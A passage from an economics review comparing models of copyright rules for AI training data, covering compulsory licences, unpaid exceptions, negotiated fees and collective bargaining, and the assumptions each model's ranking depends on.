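Peukert derived the exponent from how unevenly the LAION images are spread across image types. The exponent therefore measures the loss of variety in a collection, not the loss of quality in an AI model trained on it. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, opt-outs lowered quality mainly in specialised fields. The economic model also leaves out the large publishers that block crawlers and then sell access.

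### How quickly training data goes stale

Nobody has estimated the exponent on freshness. Peukert chose 0.5 on the reasoning that partial renewal preserves most of the value of the stock. His formulas show how much depends on that choice:

| Exponent on freshness | Value of AI after a 21.4% fall in new works | Welfare under an unpaid exception, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 101.5 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 99.1 |
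| 0.1 | 98% | 96.7 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 90.0 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 79.8 |
| 1 | 79% | 62.7 |

The compulsory licence yields $98.8 billion, which is more than the exception yields unless the exponent is below about 0.06. The difference is $19 billion at an exponent of 0.5 but only about $2 billion at 0.1.

Evidence on how fast data loses value is indirect. In a field experiment on a news site, personalised recommendations without new click data lost half their advantage in 17 hours and all of it in a day and a half. But clicks are records of readers' behaviour, not creative works. Scientific papers in many fields have citation half-lives of five to ten years. For language models, Peukert infers a data half-life of three to five years from research showing that models trained on data up to 2019 were still useful for general tasks in 2025. That finding would fit a much longer half-life just as well.

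From these sources he assumes that 1.5 per cent of the stock goes out of date each month. At that rate, a 21.4 per cent shortfall in new works would leave the useful stock about 3.6 per cent smaller after a year. The $19 billion is best read as a loss that builds up over many years, though the model includes all of it from the start.

The model also assumes that, before AI, creators were producing just enough to replace what went out of date. If they had been producing 30 per cent more than they needed to, a 21.4 per cent fall would do no harm. Such a surplus is quite possible for music and books, where output grew enormously after digitisation. It is less likely for local news or specialised research.

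Developers can get fresh information without retraining, because a system that searches the web when someone asks a question can summarise this morning's news even if its training ended a year ago. A reporter still has to write the story, but the payment that matters would then be for retrieving it, and a licence limited to training would not cover retrieval.

Text generated by AI is another possible substitute for new human work. Repeated training on it can cause model collapse, as Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024, but mixing it with human work and discarding the mistakes is safer. Mistakes are easiest to find in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Nobody can check a generated report of a council meeting without finding out what happened there. Synthetic data is therefore a better substitute for textbooks and code than for journalism, and a single exponent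 for all works doesn't capture that difference.

Another doubt is that the model holds training methods fixed. Peukert argues that better methods would mostly increase the value of AI under every rule and leave the ranking of the rules unchanged. That seems right unless better methods also let developers need fewer new works, which would lower the exponent on freshness and reduce the advantage of the compulsory licence.

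### What it costs to bring new works back

The compulsory licence looks like good value because new works cost so little to produce in the model. Each percentage point of missing works costs society about $1 billion a year, but creators can replace those works for about $0.1 billion.

Peukert puts the cost of a work at $1.64, based on a 2011 estimate for songs, adjusted for inflation. That is less than the roughly $10 an artist paid to put a song on iTunes. The quantity of works is even harder to interpret. The model's stock is 404 units, the same number as in the demand survey. Replacing 1.5 per cent of the stock each month takes about 6 units, of which 21.4 per cent, or 1.3 units, is missing. Multiplying 1.3 by $1.64 gives 2.13, close to the 2.2 in the reported $2.2 billion. The reported figure therefore seems to come from multiplying the cost of a song by a number that does not count songs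 or any other works.

The film estimates suggest a higher cost. With the Indian elasticity of 0.7, reversing a 21.4 per cent fall requires a 39 per cent rise in creators' pay. A $2.2 billion fund would achieve that only if all the creators whose work a model learns from together earned less than about $5.6 billion a year. American recording companies alone took in $13.5 billion in 2017. That figure is company revenue, so it overstates what musicians earned, but it covers only one kind of work.

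If new works cost ten times as much as the model assumes, a royalty large enough to fund them would raise the price of AI so much that the unpaid exception would rank above the royalty. The ranking therefore depends as much on how creators respond to pay as on how quickly data becomes outdated.

### Bargaining over one work, or over millions

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) models a negotiated licence between one owner and one developer, such as a publisher and the maker of a tool that summarises its books. The owner first decides how much to invest in quality, then the two sides negotiate, and then the developer trains its model.

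In this model, copyright affects the price of a deal but not whether the owner and the developer reach one, because they will agree to any use that makes them jointly better off. Without copyright, the developer can use the work even if the talks fail, so the owner has little to bargain with and invests less. Suppose the work is moderately useful for training (0.5 on the model's scale) and an AI user has a one in five chance of getting it from the AI without buying it. The owner then chooses a quality of 0.20 without copyright and 0.35 with it. The higher quality also improves AI training, and society is better off.

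For a large general-purpose model, where such talks are impossible, Gans assumes that copyright keeps the works out of training because damages would be ruinous. The choice is then between better AI and better-funded creators. Free use is the better rule if the works are useful enough for training relative to the sales they lose to AI. Usefulness has to exceed 0.025 if AI users have on average a one in five chance of getting a work for free, and 1.6, or 64 times as much, if the chance is four in five.

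Gans then proposes a rule outside the usual four. Developers could train on everything, and any owner whose losses later exceeded a set threshold could claim the lost profits. Developers would get wide access, and the creators who lost the most to AI would keep their income. In the model, a lower threshold is better as long as the AI company can afford the claims.

The weakness is that the loss can be hard to prove. A court could probably estimate the harm from a chatbot that reproduces the text of a particular novel. Market dilution, such as a flood of AI-generated romance novels, would be much harder to trace to training on one author's books. Claims after the event can also take years, as the ROSS case did, and a freelance writer may be unable to wait.

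Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose a stricter test of dependence on a particular work, under which an output infringes if the system could not have produced it without that work in its training data. In their model, the test matters less as the training collection grows, because almost any output could be produced from several starting points. It continues to matter only if truly distinctive works keep appearing. Payments based on it would go to a few very original creators.

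### When unused works run out

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, ask how the best rule changes over time. In the first of their model's two periods, creators decide whether to work by hand, use AI or make nothing. In the second, the AI company trains a better model on the available human work and pays a fee per work, set by the regulator.

Suppose a story costs $30 to write and a good one earns $60. Leaving AI tools aside, people will write if at least half their stories turn out well. If AI developers also pay a $20 fee for each good story, the success rate needed to make writing worthwhile falls to 37.5 per cent. If success rates are spread evenly from zero to 100 per cent, the share of people who write rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

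When plenty of unused works exist, the developer does not need the extra writing that a fee encourages, and the fee only makes training more expensive. Free use is then best for the quality of AI, creators' later income and society as a whole. Once the developer has used up the old works, it depends on new ones. A moderate fee is then best, because free use brings in too little human work. If the fee is very high, the developer stops buying data, so creators receive nothing and the model does not improve.

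Yang and Zhang suggest that video models are still in the first situation and that text models may be in the second. The right rule could therefore differ between media and change as developers work through the stock. Their result depends on the assumption that only good human work improves a model. This assumption is weakest where developers can generate and check their own data.

In Yang and Zhang's model, the best fee also depends on whether AI output gets copyright protection. Strong protection makes AI-assisted work more profitable, so fewer people create by hand, and a training fee can offset that. Free use does less harm when protection is weak, because more people keep working by hand. American courts have refused to protect images generated by AI, while Chinese courts have protected some. After one American ruling, prices for AI art on large freelance platforms fell by about 32 per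 cent, according to research they cite. In the model, weaker protection makes free use easier to justify in the United States than in China.

### When AI companies set the price

In Peukert's model of negotiated licences, owners bargain so well that they take nearly all the revenue. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, instead assume that a single AI company sets the price and creators can only decide how much work to do at that price.

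Suppose each day that an illustrator spends improving her work is worth $100 to the company. The first day costs her $10 in effort and lost time, the second $20, and so on. Society gains from every day up to the tenth. But the company would have to offer $100 a day to get ten days, which would leave it no profit. Its profit is highest when it offers $50 a day. She then works five days, and the company makes $250. A clear legal right to refuse does not help her, because she is still better off accepting $50 a day than refusing.

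The shortfall is largest for the most original creators, who do about half as much as would be best. Creators whose work resembles everyone else's do up to about 79 per cent of the best amount in a large market of similar creators. Dai and colleagues call this difference the originality penalty. It arises because extra effort from similar creators adds little value, so the company gains little by cutting it further.

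The problem can get worse as AI improves, because ordinary creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. Such work is worth little for training, so the price paid to all creators falls and original creators leave. Beyond a certain point, no amount of similar work improves the model. Unlike ordinary model collapse, this happens even though people keep supplying new works. The result depends on the developer paying everyone the same price and considering only immediate profit. A developer that could recognise original work and pay more for it would avoid much of the problem.

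The proposed remedy is a body like a collecting society, but with more power. It would bargain for all creators at once, pay them for each unit of effort and add a fixed sum that reflected their contribution. Dai and colleagues assume that this body knows how original everyone's work is, and accept that setting the price would be difficult in practice. Today it could use what readers pay for a book as a guide, but it would lose that guide for any kind of writing whose main market became AI training.

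The model overstates the harm from free use. Its creators earn money only from the AI company, so they stop working entirely if it doesn't pay them. Real writers also sell to readers, and composers produced great music in places without copyright. The model's account of bargaining is more realistic for individuals. A self-published novelist can only accept or reject a developer's offer, while News Corp can negotiate. In 1909, members of Congress worried that composers would be in the same weak bargaining position, because they might have only one piano-roll company to sell to.

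### When a platform sells both human and AI work

In Luo and colleagues' model of an image platform, paying photographers for AI training can reduce their sales. The quality and price of the AI images stay the same, but the platform raises the price of human pictures, and the less skilled photographer loses all her sales.

Society as a whole still gains, because more customers get an image made exactly to their taste. Customers lose, however, because the platform charges them everything the AI image is worth to them. As AI improves, the platform raises the price of human pictures until nobody buys them. Without payment, it would have held that price steady to keep the photographers. The effect weakens if describing an image to the AI takes a lot of effort, because customers then go back to human work.

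Payment makes users worse off in Luo and colleagues' model but better off in Peukert's, because Luo and colleagues assume that payment leads to no new works. Customers therefore pay more without getting better AI. If creators respond to training payments as weakly as Hollywood responded to rising revenue, users should expect something closer to Luo and colleagues' result.

### Which rule wins under which assumption

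| Assumption | Rule that does best | Model | Evidence from earlier markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid training reduces new work, AI needs fresh works and modest pay restores them | Compulsory licence | Peukert | Indian film output fell with revenue, but Hollywood's barely rose with it |
| The fee stays too low for decades | The compulsory licence loses much of its lead | Peukert | The American song fee lost 85 per cent of its real value |
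| Plenty of unused works remain | Unpaid exception | Yang and Zhang | Scientists made much more use of German books once reprints were available |
| Unused works have run out | A moderate fee | Yang and Zhang | Italian composers wrote more once theatres had to pay for repeat performances |
| Owner and developer can find each other and bargain | Negotiated licence | Gans | Film studios negotiated for songs one at a time |
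| Bargaining is impossible, but courts can measure harm | Free use, with damages for large losses | Gans | Economists still disagree about how many music sales piracy displaced |
| AI companies dictate prices | Collective bargaining | Dai and colleagues | One firm nearly gained control of music for player pianos |
| A platform prices both human and AI work, and payment brings no new works | Payment helps creators and hurts users | Luo and colleagues | None of the historical studies tests this |
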